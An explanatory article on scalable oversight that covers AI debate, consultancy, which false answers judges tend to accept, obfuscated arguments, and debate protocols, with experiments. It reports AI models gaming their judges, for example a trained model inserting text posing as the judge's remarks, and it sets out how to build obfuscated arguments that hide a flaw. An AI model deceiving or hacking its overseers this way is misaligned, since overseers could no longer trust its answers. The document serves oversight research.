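# Why some false answers are easier to defend than others in AI debate and oversight

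## What it means for a judge's errors to depend on the answer

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how a weaker supervisor, either a person or a smaller, more trusted model, can check the work of a stronger AI system. Much of AI training already depends on approval. A person or a model rates outputs, and training makes highly rated ones more common. When the system knows things its rater does not, the ratings start to reflect what looks right rather than what is right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that AI safety research itself includes many tasks like this, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Systematic flaws are a problem because the system can learn to produce the outputs that its rater consistently misjudges, which it couldn't do if the rater's errors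 were random noise.

In some proposals, AI systems argue before a judge, the person or weaker model that decides which answer is right. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, and the judge can usually ask it questions but hears no opponent. Suppose the judge wants to know whether a tenant may leave a two-year lease early, but has no time to read the lease's sixty pages. The consultant, instructed to argue "yes", quotes clause 14, which lets a tenant leave on sixty days' notice. The judge asks whether anything else in the lease limits clause 14, and the consultant replies that nothing does. The judge decides for "yes", which is wrong because clause 31 limits clause 14 to leases of three years or more.

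In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or for and against one answer. In the lease example, a second system now argues "no" and quotes clause 31. The first system answers that the lease renews automatically, so it will run past three years. The second quotes the definitions page, which counts each renewal as a new lease. The judge decides for "no" after reading three short passages.

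Experimenters usually assign the answers, so that a consultant argues for the correct one half the time. Researchers call a debater or consultant honest if it argues for the correct answer and dishonest if it argues for an incorrect one, whatever it believes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which a system may learn to sound truthful without being truthful.

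The hope for debate rests on a premise that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) stated in *AI safety via debate*: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a system trained to win should end up telling the truth. They wrote that whether the premise is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. Even where it is true on average, it may not hold for every kind of lie. A judge could see through nineteen lies in twenty and still fall for the same kind every time.

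OpenAI's small debate experiment with handwritten digits is an example. The judge, an image classifier, had to name a digit from six pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, each claimed a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with debate. The liar's wins clustered on two digits. The blog post *AI safety via debate* (2018), which accompanied the paper, reports that "some digits are better lies than others" and that it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The researchers suspected that this was because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest debater could not point to the dark gap where an 8 would have a stroke. The judge's errors showed no obvious pattern when the pixels were random, only when an opponent was searching for pixels that would mislead it.

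Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also observed that some answers are easier to defend than others, which makes a raw win rate an unfair measure of a debater's skill. They therefore had each pair of debaters swap sides and averaged the results. This is the right correction for ranking debaters, but it removes the differences between answers that would show which falsehoods get past the judge.

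### Answer classes

An answer class is a group of answers that share a feature affecting how easily a debater can defend them. The feature can be the verdict the debater asks for or something in the answer's content.

Verdicts come in when a proposer, a system that offers a solution, faces a judge who must accept or reject it, perhaps with help from a critic, a system that assesses or attacks the solution. "This solution is right" and "this solution is wrong" are then two answer classes, whatever the solution says. Setting the judge's verdict against the truth gives four outcomes:

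| | The solution is correct | The solution is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| **Judge rejects** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect answers that a judge endorses, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it turns down. Much of the literature calls these errors false positives and false negatives. False acceptances do more damage in training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a false acceptance teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds a reward from good work.

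Content cuts across this. A false answer may match what the judge already believes, and Irving and his co-authors worried that no argument would then dislodge it, because people tend to judge arguments by whether they like the conclusion. It may assert an absence. The consultant who said that nothing else in the lease limits clause 14 had nothing to produce, whereas a consultant who claimed that clause 40 waives the restriction would have had to show clause 40. Or it may simply take long to check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes misleading arguments that look plausible and need extensive counter-argument to disprove, which favours the liar whenever the judge's patience is short. (At the far end are obfuscated arguments, in which nobody can locate the flaw.)

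The truth can also be the harder side to defend. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) imagine a system debating which word is most likely to come next in a document. The system may be excellent at identifying the right word from statistical patterns that it cannot put into an argument, yet find it much easier to argue for some other word. Debate training might then reward the more defensible answer over the more accurate one. So the ease of defending a false answer means little unless it is compared with the ease of defending the truth on the same question.

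### Two judges, both right 75% of the time

A judge has answer-dependent error when its error rate differs between classes of answers. Suppose two judges hear consultants, half of whom are honest. The even judge is right 75% of the time with both honest and dishonest consultants. The trusting judge is right 95% of the time with honest consultants and 55% of the time with dishonest ones.

| | Even judge | Trusting judge |
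|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate | 25% | 5% |
| False acceptance rate | 25% | 45% |
| Accuracy, half of consultants honest | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy, nine in ten honest | 75% | 91% |
| Accuracy, one in ten honest | 75% | 59% |
| Share of endorsed answers that are correct (half honest) | 75% | 68% |

The two judges would look equal in an evaluation that reported only the overall figure. In one that used mostly honest consultants, the trusting judge would score 16 points higher, but choosing it for that reason would be a mistake if the systems later became less honest.

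Gaps of this kind occur in practice, though not always in the expected direction. Michael and his colleagues found that dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right more often when it was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%), apparently because GPT-4 was bad at lying and judges could tell when its arguments didn't hold up.

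As described so far, the trusting judge rewards honesty as much as the even judge does. An honest consultant wins 95% of the time before the trusting judge and a dishonest one 45%, while the figures for the even judge are 75% and 25%. Honesty therefore raises the win rate by 50 percentage points before either judge. Statisticians call this margin Youden's index, J, which is one minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate. Both judges have J = 0.5. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain that J sets the strength of the learning signal if errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. False acceptances still seem to do somewhat more harm at the same J. In one code-generation experiment in the survey, a grader with mostly false acceptances led to a final score of 14.6, compared with 16.0 for one with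 mostly false rejections and 20.8 for one without errors.

For these judges to accept some false answers more often than true ones, their error rates must also vary with the content of the false answers. Suppose the trusting judge accepts one-tenth of false answers 99% of the time and the rest 39% of the time. Its overall false acceptance rate is still 45% (0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 39%), but it accepts that tenth more often than it accepts true answers (99% against 95%). The even judge could have such a class too, since accepting a tenth of false answers 97% of the time and the rest 17% of the time averages to 25%. Comparing a judge's accuracy on honest and dishonest speakers is therefore only a first step, and a good result there does not rule out a class of false answers that the judge usually accepts.

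*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024), a proposal to let the AI system choose which side it argues for, states the condition separately for each question. A system that is disposed to mislead and can accurately predict how convincing each side can be made gives the correct answer only where the correct side is more convincing. Even a 50-point average advantage for the truth doesn't show what happens on the questions where the incorrect side is more convincing.

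### Why training leads to the worst class

Training that rewards winning makes a system repeat the choices that win. Falsehoods of the kind the judge is worst at detecting win more often than other falsehoods, so if the system can influence which answer it defends, they make up a growing share of the answers the judge evaluates. The judge's error rate then rises even though the judge has not changed.

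A toy calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose a system starts with 80% correct answers, 18% ordinary false ones and 2% from the weak class, and the trusting judge accepts them at the rates above, 95%, 39% and 99% respectively. The judge's initial accuracy is 87%. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to one. Ordinary false answers vanish almost at once, so training appears to work at first, but the ratio of weak-class answers to correct ones grows by about 4% every round. After some 90 rounds the two are equally common and the judge is right a little less than half the time. After 180 rounds, accuracy is about 3%. Real training algorithms are messier, and a fixed opponent or a changing judge would alter the numbers, but the weak class gains on correct answers whenever the judge accepts it more often.

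Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the mechanism by planting errors. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with an automatic checker in place of the judge. When the checker accepted a fifth of wrong answers at random, or rejected half of the right ones, the models learned more slowly but mostly reached a similar accuracy. Then they had the checker accept any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", a model learned to open with it and then do mostly sound arithmetic; it improved for a while and stalled. When the word was "python", it learned to write imitation code and put an arbitrary number in the output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", against 85.6% with a faultless checker.

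The study's most telling comparison is between two checkers that accepted near misses. One accepted wrong answers within a set distance of the true value on either side. The other accepted them on only one side, so it made fewer errors at the start, but training with it produced worse results, apparently because the model learned a consistent bias from the one-sided reward. By contrast, a checker that rejected every answer in English began with a false rejection rate close to 100%, yet one of the models switched to Chinese and kept improving.

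These checkers were crude rules that took no arguments as input. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw a similar drift with a language model as judge. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems to win the approval of a weaker, fixed Gemini model. Without an opponent, approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The trained model turned to judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a systematic weakness of the judge instead of by being right. It declared problems flawed and inserted remarks written as if by the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained remarks posing as the judge's or the critic's. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts much more reliable, as long as the researchers capped the length of the critiques.

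In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of the questions they normally meet. But debaters influence which questions reach the judge, and trained debaters might steer towards questions that are rare in ordinary life and that judges almost always get wrong. Judges could then be wrong on 1% of ordinary questions and on most of the questions that decide debates.

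This argument is limited because a system can exploit only what it can find. Egashira and colleagues found that rare triggers that went with bad arithmetic faded out during training, because the model seldom produced them and lost reward elsewhere when it did. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stresses that errors in unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers run on code, persist on particular tasks, unlike the random noise in most robustness studies. That persistence should make the errors exploitable. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that in one experiment, leaky tests inflated the training reward without hurting accuracy on new problems, and false acceptances did not grow over 800 training steps. The class to worry about is the worst one the system can find, and a stronger system can find more classes.

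## What theory says about which falsehoods are hard to refute

The claim that 8,051 is prime takes one line to refute, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. The judge can check the multiplication without knowing how anyone found the factors. The claim that 8,053 is composite is also false, but it has no refutation that short. An honest debater using plain division would have to rule out all 24 primes up to 89. Requiring whoever says "composite" to name a factor makes the lie easier to refute. If the liar names 61, for example, a single division shows that 61 is not a factor.

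Claims about code work the same way. A single input on which the program gives a wrong result is enough to refute a false claim that the code has no flaw. If a critic falsely claims that the code has a flaw but doesn't say where, refuting the claim takes an argument that covers every input. If the critic has to name an input, the defender can run the program on it. So a false claim that something is absent always has a short refutation, but a false claim that something exists has one only if the person making it must be specific.

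A short refutation is useful only if the honest debater can find it and the judge can recognise it. The first theorems about debate assumed both, and later theorists have tried to drop one assumption or the other.

### Debaters who can find every flaw

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. This judge can settle only questions in the class P by itself. If it hears one debater, it can settle any question in the class NP, where "yes" has a short, checkable proof, because the debater will find the proof if there is one. When there are two debaters, Alice wins only if she can make a statement to which Bob has no good answer, and further rounds add replies to replies. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the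 question's length, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Suppose Alice says that there are 169 primes below 1,000, which is one too many. She must also say how many there are in each half of the range. The true figures are 95 below 500 and 73 above, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half, and the process repeats. After about ten halvings a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has only added a few pairs of numbers and tested one. Doubling the range adds only one round.

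In this idealised setting every false answer loses, so no class of falsehoods is safer than another. For this to hold, Bob must know which half is wrong, which may mean counting the primes himself. Both debaters must also play optimally, the judge must get the last step right, and the debaters must be unable to misreport the facts they reveal. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. They also describe a kind of question on which the simple protocol fails. If Alice simulates a random process, she can choose the noise so that every step is plausible but the outcome is extremely improbable, which leaves Bob no single step to object to.

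Later results strengthened the idealised debate. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues added cross-examination, in which a debater questions copies of the opponent that cannot see what was said later in the debate. In theory this extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any PSPACE problem, the number of queries the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Neither result helps a debater who knows that a claim is false but cannot say where the error is.

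### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes, Christiano and their collaborators at OpenAI tested debate on people. Debaters who understood a tricky physics problem argued before judges who did not. One problem was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

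The researchers changed the debate rules several times because dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win. Some dodged questions, so the researchers limited each round to one disputed claim. Others made ambiguous statements and later picked whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers introduced cross-examination. Overconfidence also helped dishonest debaters. If a claim is 98% likely to be true and the liar calls it 99.99% likely, a judge who rewards whichever debater came closer to the outcome will prefer the liar 98% of the time. To prevent this, the researchers scored stated probabilities in a way that penalises overconfidence.

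One tactic still worked after all of these changes. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither debater can locate. The method for constructing one is easiest to follow in formal logic. Suppose the liar has to defend a false claim F.

1. The liar picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, has an even chance of being true.
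2. The liar asserts "A" and "A implies F", which together prove F. Exactly one of the two is false. If A is true, the implication fails, and if A is false, the first assertion does.
3. The liar supports each assertion with two more. For A, the liar picks a new even-odds statement B and asserts "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A is true". There are now four assertions, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.
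4. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 assertions. One is false, and the chance that it is any particular one is below 0.1%.

The honest debater knows that F is false, and so knows that the argument contains an error. But when asked to point to the error, the debater can only say that each assertion is probably correct.

RSA-2048 is a more concrete example. It is a 617-digit number known to be composite, because quick tests can show that a number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater could claim that it is prime by picking a suitable number X and asserting that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these assertions must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a well-briefed judge, who could learn to distrust any argument that depends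 on a notoriously hard problem. They were more worried by their physics debates, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they studied and saw no obvious way to tell those arguments from honest ones.

A flawed argument can be hard to refute even if nobody planned the flaw. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 0.1% chance of error. The probability that it contains at least one flaw is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63.2%. A critic is right to call the argument unreliable, but the defender can reply that any step the critic names is 99.9% likely to be sound. If the judge checks ten steps at random, all ten will be correct 99% of the time, and that result lowers the probability of a flaw only to 62.9%. To the judge, a sound argument of the same length looks almost identical.

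How the judge treats such arguments determines which errors occur. Under the OpenAI team's rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw, so obfuscation led judges to accept false arguments. A judge who instead rejects every long argument that depends on all of its steps will also reject honest ones. Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments about physics were of this kind. They already ran to about 30 claims each when less than half written out, and on the final claims the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

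Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short enough to search or because only many flaws together could make it wrong. The logical method is general, but their evidence came from a small group of skilled people and one kind of problem, and they had not tested systematically whether other experts could find the errors.

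### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

One way to stop obfuscation is to leave no step unexplained. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads all of it and names one step he thinks is wrong, and a person checks only that step. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant. In the logical recipe above, Alice could no longer stop at an assertion that nobody can settle, but would have to support it with steps that a person can check. Bob, who can predict what a person would say, would check every one.

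The protocol also handles matters of opinion and randomness. In one example, Alice reviews the research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because she estimates that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters vote, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters. The two debaters generate each random number jointly, so Alice can no longer choose numbers that favor her.

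The drawback is that a step-by-step argument that a person could check may be too long to write, even when a system can reach the answer quickly through patterns it has learned from vast amounts of data. To defend such an answer, Alice needs to be able to state a broad claim and expand only the part under dispute, but this also makes obfuscation possible.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) describe a debate that Bob can win without finding the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then picks the subclaim whose probability she thinks is most wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. She earns a reward if Bob's probabilities for the new subclaims contradict his earlier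 one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

If one of 1,000 subclaims is false and neither Bob nor Alice knows which, Bob can give each a 99.9% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's figure is off by only a tenth of a percentage point and Alice scores almost nothing. (The theorem allows only a small, fixed number of subclaims per round, so in practice the thousand might come from three rounds that each split a claim into ten.) Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some version of Bob can do this with not much more computing power than she has. But their proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs to know the true answers, so it does not show how to train him.

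Bob's new freedom can also hurt an honest Alice, because he can spread small doubts over a correct argument. If he calls each of 1,000 sound steps 99.9% likely, the probability that all of them hold drops to 37%. The theorem therefore has a stability condition. An argument is stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by less than some small amount δ changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρδ, where ρ is below 1 (the main theorem uses one half). The chain of 1,000 steps is far from stable, since a change of 0.1 points in each step moves the conclusion by 63 points.

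The protocol defeats incorrect arguments whether or not they are stable, but correct arguments need stability to win. When stability fails, the false answers that remain defensible are therefore denials of true claims with delicate support, such as "that proof cannot be trusted" or "that program must have a bug somewhere". The protocol avoids false acceptances in exchange for more false rejections.

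Alice can sometimes make a delicate argument stable by offering many independent pieces of evidence for each point and letting the majority decide. But this can again lead the judge to accept a false answer, because the protocol does not check that the evidence is independent. If 99 studies all rely on the same faulty dataset, a false conclusion can look very stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the judge would have to establish independence by other means.

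The guarantee is also an average over questions. At equilibrium Alice answers all but a small share of questions correctly, but the theorem allows that share to be a single answer class on which she is always wrong.

### A guarantee for every question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that covers the same stable problems and removes this gap. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but now she also says which are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person can judge it.

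The exact definition of sensitivity uses critical sets of subclaims. A set is critical if reversing Alice's answers to all the subclaims in it would reverse her conclusion. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in each critical set add up to at least 1. The sensitivity S is the smallest total weight that meets this condition (the technical name is fractional block sensitivity). Bob uses weights that total S and picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she has lied about form a critical set with a weight of at least 1, so Bob picks a lie with a probability of at least 1/S.

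Li and colleagues count a claim as true if most of the published papers on it support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a false claim. At most 49 really do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66, and Bob will find a lie about a quarter of the time if he checks one at random. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support it, a single lie is enough to mislead the judge, and Bob may have to check all 50 papers to find it.

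| Alice's claim | Fewest lies that could make it false | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most papers agree (66 of 99) | 17 | about 4 | at least 1 in 4 |
| Most papers agree (50 of 99) | 1 | 50 | at least 1 in 50 |
| All 1,000 steps are sound | 1 | 1,000 | at least 1 in 1,000 |
| The argument fails, because step 412 is wrong | 1 | 1 | certain |

The last two rows quantify the difference between claiming "this code has no flaw" and claiming "this code has a flaw". Someone who claims there is a flaw and has to say where it is can lie about only that one place, so Bob knows where to look, while someone who says that 1,000 steps are all correct can hide a lie in any of them.

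When the debate runs through several levels, Bob's chances of catching the lie at each level multiply. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lying Alice in each debate. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so a single loss exposes a liar, and 293 debates are enough to catch one with 99% probability. If each claim rested on 99 others, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements.

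The guarantee holds for each question separately, so it covers every class of questions as long as the final human judgements are correct. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so one player has to commit before the other responds (a Stackelberg equilibrium). Li and colleagues expect the stronger equilibrium, in which honesty is best whatever the other debater does, to be much easier to reach in training.

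The protocol does not work for delicate arguments. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support a claim, Alice loses whether she correctly says 50 or falsely says 49. The honest answer to such a question may be that debate cannot settle it, and Irving and his co-authors wanted judges to reward a debater who argues this successfully. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol would do much better if it treats the judge as a black box that can only be asked questions. Any such protocol needs a number of human judgements proportional to S multiplied by itself once per level. To do better, researchers would have to assume more about how human judgement works.

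Even a protocol without an opponent faces a similar limit. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, shows that a single AI system can prove its answers to a weak judge if the conclusion would survive errors in a small fraction of the judgements behind it. According to Li and colleagues, this is a special case of low sensitivity. (Chen and her co-authors have a second method, which requires the judgements to follow a simple algebraic pattern.)

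### A judge who is wrong about a whole class

All of these protocols end with a human judgement, which the theorems treat as correct or as subject only to random noise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) left open what happens if the judge answers some subset of questions wrongly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, sets out what one would have to establish to argue that an AI system is safe because of its debate training, including a limit on the judge's systematic errors.

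That limit can be stated formally using Irving's assumption that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of some distribution of questions. Nobody knows which questions the judge gets wrong. Suppose that ε is 2% and that 200 out of 10,000 questions ask whether a scientist chose the right statistical test. A judge who gets all 200 wrong and the other 9,800 right is 98% accurate overall and satisfies the assumption. A jury would not help if its members shared the misconception behind these errors.

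The class also matters more in debate than its size suggests. If an honest argument depends on 50 human judgements drawn at random from the same distribution, the probability that it avoids the class is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. In the other 64% of cases, a dishonest opponent can attack a true claim from the class, and the judge will side with the attacker. A dishonest proposer's task is even easier, because it needs only one false claim from the class and can build its argument around that claim.

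Irving's remedy is to let the critic, Bob, overrule the judge on some questions. Before the debate, Bob commits to a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions in the distribution as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob decides the answer. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any ε of the questions. To keep Bob consistent, the protocol saves a copy of him at the start and restarts from that copy each time it asks whether a question is marked. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues suggest a similar but simpler remedy, letting debaters block types of claims that people tend to get wrong.

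The rule limits only the total share of questions that Bob marks. Alice's argument depends on only a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob might mark exactly those and defeat almost anything she says. If he could mark only whole areas, an honest Alice could meet the standard by drawing her evidence from several of them. Irving suspects that limits on the debaters' computing power would restrict Bob to sets of questions that are easy to describe, but he has not proved it. It is also unclear how to choose ε when the questions that matter have no known answers. As with stability, the rule that protects against accepting false claims also makes true claims with narrow support harder to defend.

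### What silence should count for

Economists have studied persuasion games, in which a judge reasons well but hears only what interested parties choose to disclose. The parties can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. If a party stays silent when the judge knows it has evidence, the judge can infer that the evidence is unfavourable, because the party would have shown favourable evidence. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) considers a judge who is unsure how much the parties know. A silent party may then have unfavourable evidence or none at all, so silence should count more heavily against a party that is likely to be well informed.

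In the lease from the introduction, clause 31 stops the tenant from leaving early. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether another clause waives it. If there is a waiver, the debater who says so can read it out, but a debater who correctly says there is none has no clause to read out. Suppose also that half of such leases contain a waiver and that a debater looking for it finds it 90% of the time. In 100 disputes, the debater reads out a waiver in 45. Only five of the other 55 leases contain one, so when nobody produces a waiver, the judge should rule that there is none. This policy gives the wrong answer in 5 of the 100 disputes, whereas tossing a coin in those 55 would give the wrong answer in 27 or 28.

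The same policy fails if the debater is bad at searching. If the debater finds only one waiver in ten, 95 disputes end in silence and 45 of those leases contain a waiver, so the judge learns almost nothing from silence. Similarly, a critic who faces an obfuscated argument could not name a flaw even if there were one, and a judge who treats the critic's silence as evidence that there is no flaw will accept the false answer. The judge therefore needs to know how likely the critic would have been to find a flaw, which an honest debater often cannot demonstrate.

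Debate rules can also produce errors on particular answers even when the debaters are fully informed. In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Glazer and Rubinstein consider five facts, each equally likely to favour Alice or Bob. The judge wants to side with whoever has the majority but has time to hear only two facts. When only Alice speaks, the best rule lets her win if she can show two favourable facts from among the first three, or both of the last two. Any three favourable facts include such a pair, so she always wins when she should. She also wins wrongly in 4 of the 32 possible cases, where only two facts favour her but they are a pair the rule accepts.

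Letting Bob reply with one fact of his own reduces the errors to three. One rule that achieves this accepts only certain replies to each fact:

| Alice shows | Bob can defeat it by showing |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

Alice now wrongly wins when only facts 1 and 2 or only facts 3 and 4 favour her, and wrongly loses when only facts 1, 3 and 5 do. Hearing the opponent makes the judge more accurate on average, but the judge still gets these three cases wrong every time. A debater who could choose which cases to argue would soon learn which weak cases win.

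In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), Glazer and Rubinstein study a single speaker whose case has two aspects, each with a score between 0 and 1. The judge wants to accept the case if the scores add up to at least 1, but can check only one of them. If all scores are equally likely, the best rule is to accept when the speaker can show a score of at least two-thirds. This rule gives the wrong result one time in six. It favours cases with one strong aspect over cases that are decent on both. For example, it accepts a case with scores of 0.7 and 0.1, which should be rejected, and rejects one with scores of 0.6 and 0.6, which should be accepted.

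They also prove that the judge cannot eliminate some errors, only shift them from one case to another. Suppose a deserving case has the same first score as one undeserving case and the same second score as another. Whatever the judge does, the probabilities of error on the three cases add up to at least 1, because the speaker in either undeserving case can say what the deserving speaker would say, and the judge will notice only by checking the score that differs. The same reasoning applies to an argument of 1,000 steps of which the judge can check one. For every sound argument there are 1,000 flawed ones that differ from it in a single step. Averaged over these, the judge accepts a flawed argument at most 0.1 percentage points less often than the sound one, which matches the lower bound that Li and colleagues found for debate.

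## Experiments in which the answer to defend is assigned

Theory can show which lies an ideal debater could refute, but not how often real judges believe them. Several teams tried to measure this in 2023 and 2024, mostly with the same design. A judge gets a question and two possible answers but cannot see the text that settles the question. Either two debaters or a single consultant, all of whom can see the text, defend the answers they are assigned. The consultant is assigned the correct answer half the time. The AI models in these experiments are now several generations old, so the patterns in the errors are of more lasting interest than the accuracy figures.

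Most of the questions came from QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions, and were about old science-fiction stories. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family is travelling together. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character's plan for "a good-sized community". The other says they are travelling to make money, and quotes the grandfather's boast about a hundred million dollars. Software checks every quotation against the story, so the judge can tell if a debater invents a passage, but debaters can still quote misleadingly.

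This design is good for testing whether an opponent helps the judge, but less good for finding weak answer classes, because it excludes most of them. When the questions are about an invented story, judges have few beliefs for a liar to exploit. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges began 91% of debates between 45% and 55% confident in either answer. Rahman and colleagues later used claims about COVID-19 and the climate, on which judges did hold views. The false answer is nearly always the wrong option that earlier readers found most tempting, and Khan and colleagues removed questions with options such as "none of the above". One of the two answers is also always correct, whereas in training a judge may have to choose between two wrong answers. Julian Michael called this problem underexplored in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

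A debate between two answers also has only one error rate. A judge who is wrong has accepted the dishonest debater's answer and rejected the honest debater's, so 84% accuracy means that the dishonest debater wins 16% of the time. Errors can be split by speaker only in consultancy, where a judge may believe too many dishonest consultants, doubt too many honest ones, or both.

### What an opponent corrects

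Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to act as debaters and judges. Judges could end a session at any time, but each extra round slightly reduced their score. They were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. When GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, argued instead, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a significant difference.

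Most of the errors in human consultancy came from judges believing dishonest consultants, who succeeded 40% of the time. Since overall accuracy was 74%, judges wrongly rejected only about 12% of the honest consultants.

The researchers read every misjudged human session and recorded what went wrong, often noting more than one problem. In 52% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. The dishonest side appealed to a false intuition of the judge's in 24% of the misjudged consultancies and 29% of the misjudged debates. As a share of all sessions, hidden evidence contributed to an error in about 14% of consultancies, and false intuitions did so in about 6% of consultancies and 5% of debates. An opponent therefore seems to help the judge much more when evidence is missing than when a false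 answer feels right.

This evidence is thin, with only six or seven sessions of each kind. The researchers also did not count the sessions in which a debater appealed to a false intuition and lost, so nobody knows how often the tactic works. Many errors had little to do with the answer. In 46% of the misjudged debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in a third, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or right after changing their mind.

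Khan and colleagues ran the comparison with GPT-4-Turbo, a later OpenAI model, as the speaker and 21 trained human judges. The judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. The researchers attributed the lower accuracy in consultancies to the dishonest consultants. They plotted accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants but did not state the two rates.

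The error analysis by Khan and colleagues gives little support to the idea that intuition is a special weakness. They blamed it in only 5% of the misjudged debates and 3% of the misjudged consultancies. GPT-4-Turbo may have been worse than competitive debaters at predicting what a judge was inclined to believe. The two teams also defined the category differently, since Michael and colleagues looked for debaters who exploited an intuition, while Khan and colleagues looked for judges who relied on one.

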